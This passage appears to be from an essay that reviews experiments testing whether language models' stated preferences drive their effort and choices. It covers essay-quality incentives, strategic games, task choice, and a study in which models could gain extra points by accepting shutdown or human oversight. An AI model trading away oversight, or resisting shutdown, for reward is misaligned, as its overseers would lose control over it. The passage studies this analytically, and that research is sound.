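| Urging the model to make its best effort | 76.8% |
| Calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funding something harmful instead of nothing | 40.5% |

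Urging the models to try harder improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. For example, it lengthened the reports on technical failures by about 66 words, while a preferred outcome lengthened them by less than two. So the models were able to write better, and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

Another possible explanation is that effort has no disutility for the model. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.75, and let u be how much better the outcome is than losing. The effort is worthwhile if 0.25 × u is greater than its disutility. If that disutility is zero, the model should do its best for any outcome it likes at all, even one near the bottom of its ranking. We would then find no difference between the two versions, even though both outcomes motivated it. But a highly ranked outcome should still produce better writing than a competition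 with no prize. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of this, even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives. Widening the gap in utility had no effect either, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

One objection is that the models may not have believed that a sponsor would really pay. Their writing did get worse when the outcome was harmful, so they took some notice of the stakes, but training may have taught them to avoid helping with anything harmful, whether or not they believed it would happen. Another objection is that a model might be like a surgeon who cares more about her family than about strangers but operates equally carefully on everyone. This comparison is less convincing, because a surgeon who always did her best would not improve when urged to try harder.

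The fitted rankings predicted new choices too well to seem like artefacts of the questions, but the experiment suggests that they are not preferences in the full sense, because a preference usually makes someone more willing to act for what she prefers. The models may have a stable view about which outcomes are better, or about which answer suits an assistant, without wanting to bring about the outcomes they choose. An economist who identifies preference with choice could still call the rankings preferences, but they would be preferences about how to answer a certain kind of question.

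In other experiments, too, preferences carried over poorly from one setting to another. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck offered models one, two or three points, but choosing three also meant a period of shutdown or human oversight. A model that preferred to avoid shutdown should take the three points when the shutdown is short and give them up when it is long. According to Slama and colleagues, most of the models showed no unified set of preferences in these trade-offs. However, the models were instructed to get as many points as possible, so a model that always chose three may just have been following instructions.

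*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers about payoffs with their moves in strategic games. It looks only at the final round, when a player no longer has to plan ahead, so a failure to plan can't explain a mismatch. The fitted preferences still predicted the outcomes poorly, especially how much money the models would end up with. This result favours the view that the preferences depend on the kind of question, and it doesn't rely on a model believing in a sponsor.

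The best evidence for a rational pattern comes from Wang and colleagues. They let each model write about whatever it liked, then made up questions that called for similar writing. When the models had to choose which question to answer, nearly all of them preferred these to real questions from the website Quora. What a model writes freely therefore predicts which questions it chooses, which is the kind of agreement between settings that Zhou and Ackerman failed to find. Models may have preferences about their own tasks but not about distant outcomes such as saving pandas. Or they may just pick the questions that call for the kind of text they produce most readily.

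Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of the time. Wang and colleagues did test GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6, which already have stronger successors, but didn't offer preferred tasks as a reward for good work. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that would rather explain a concept than sort a list of words would write a better essay if explaining a concept were the reward.
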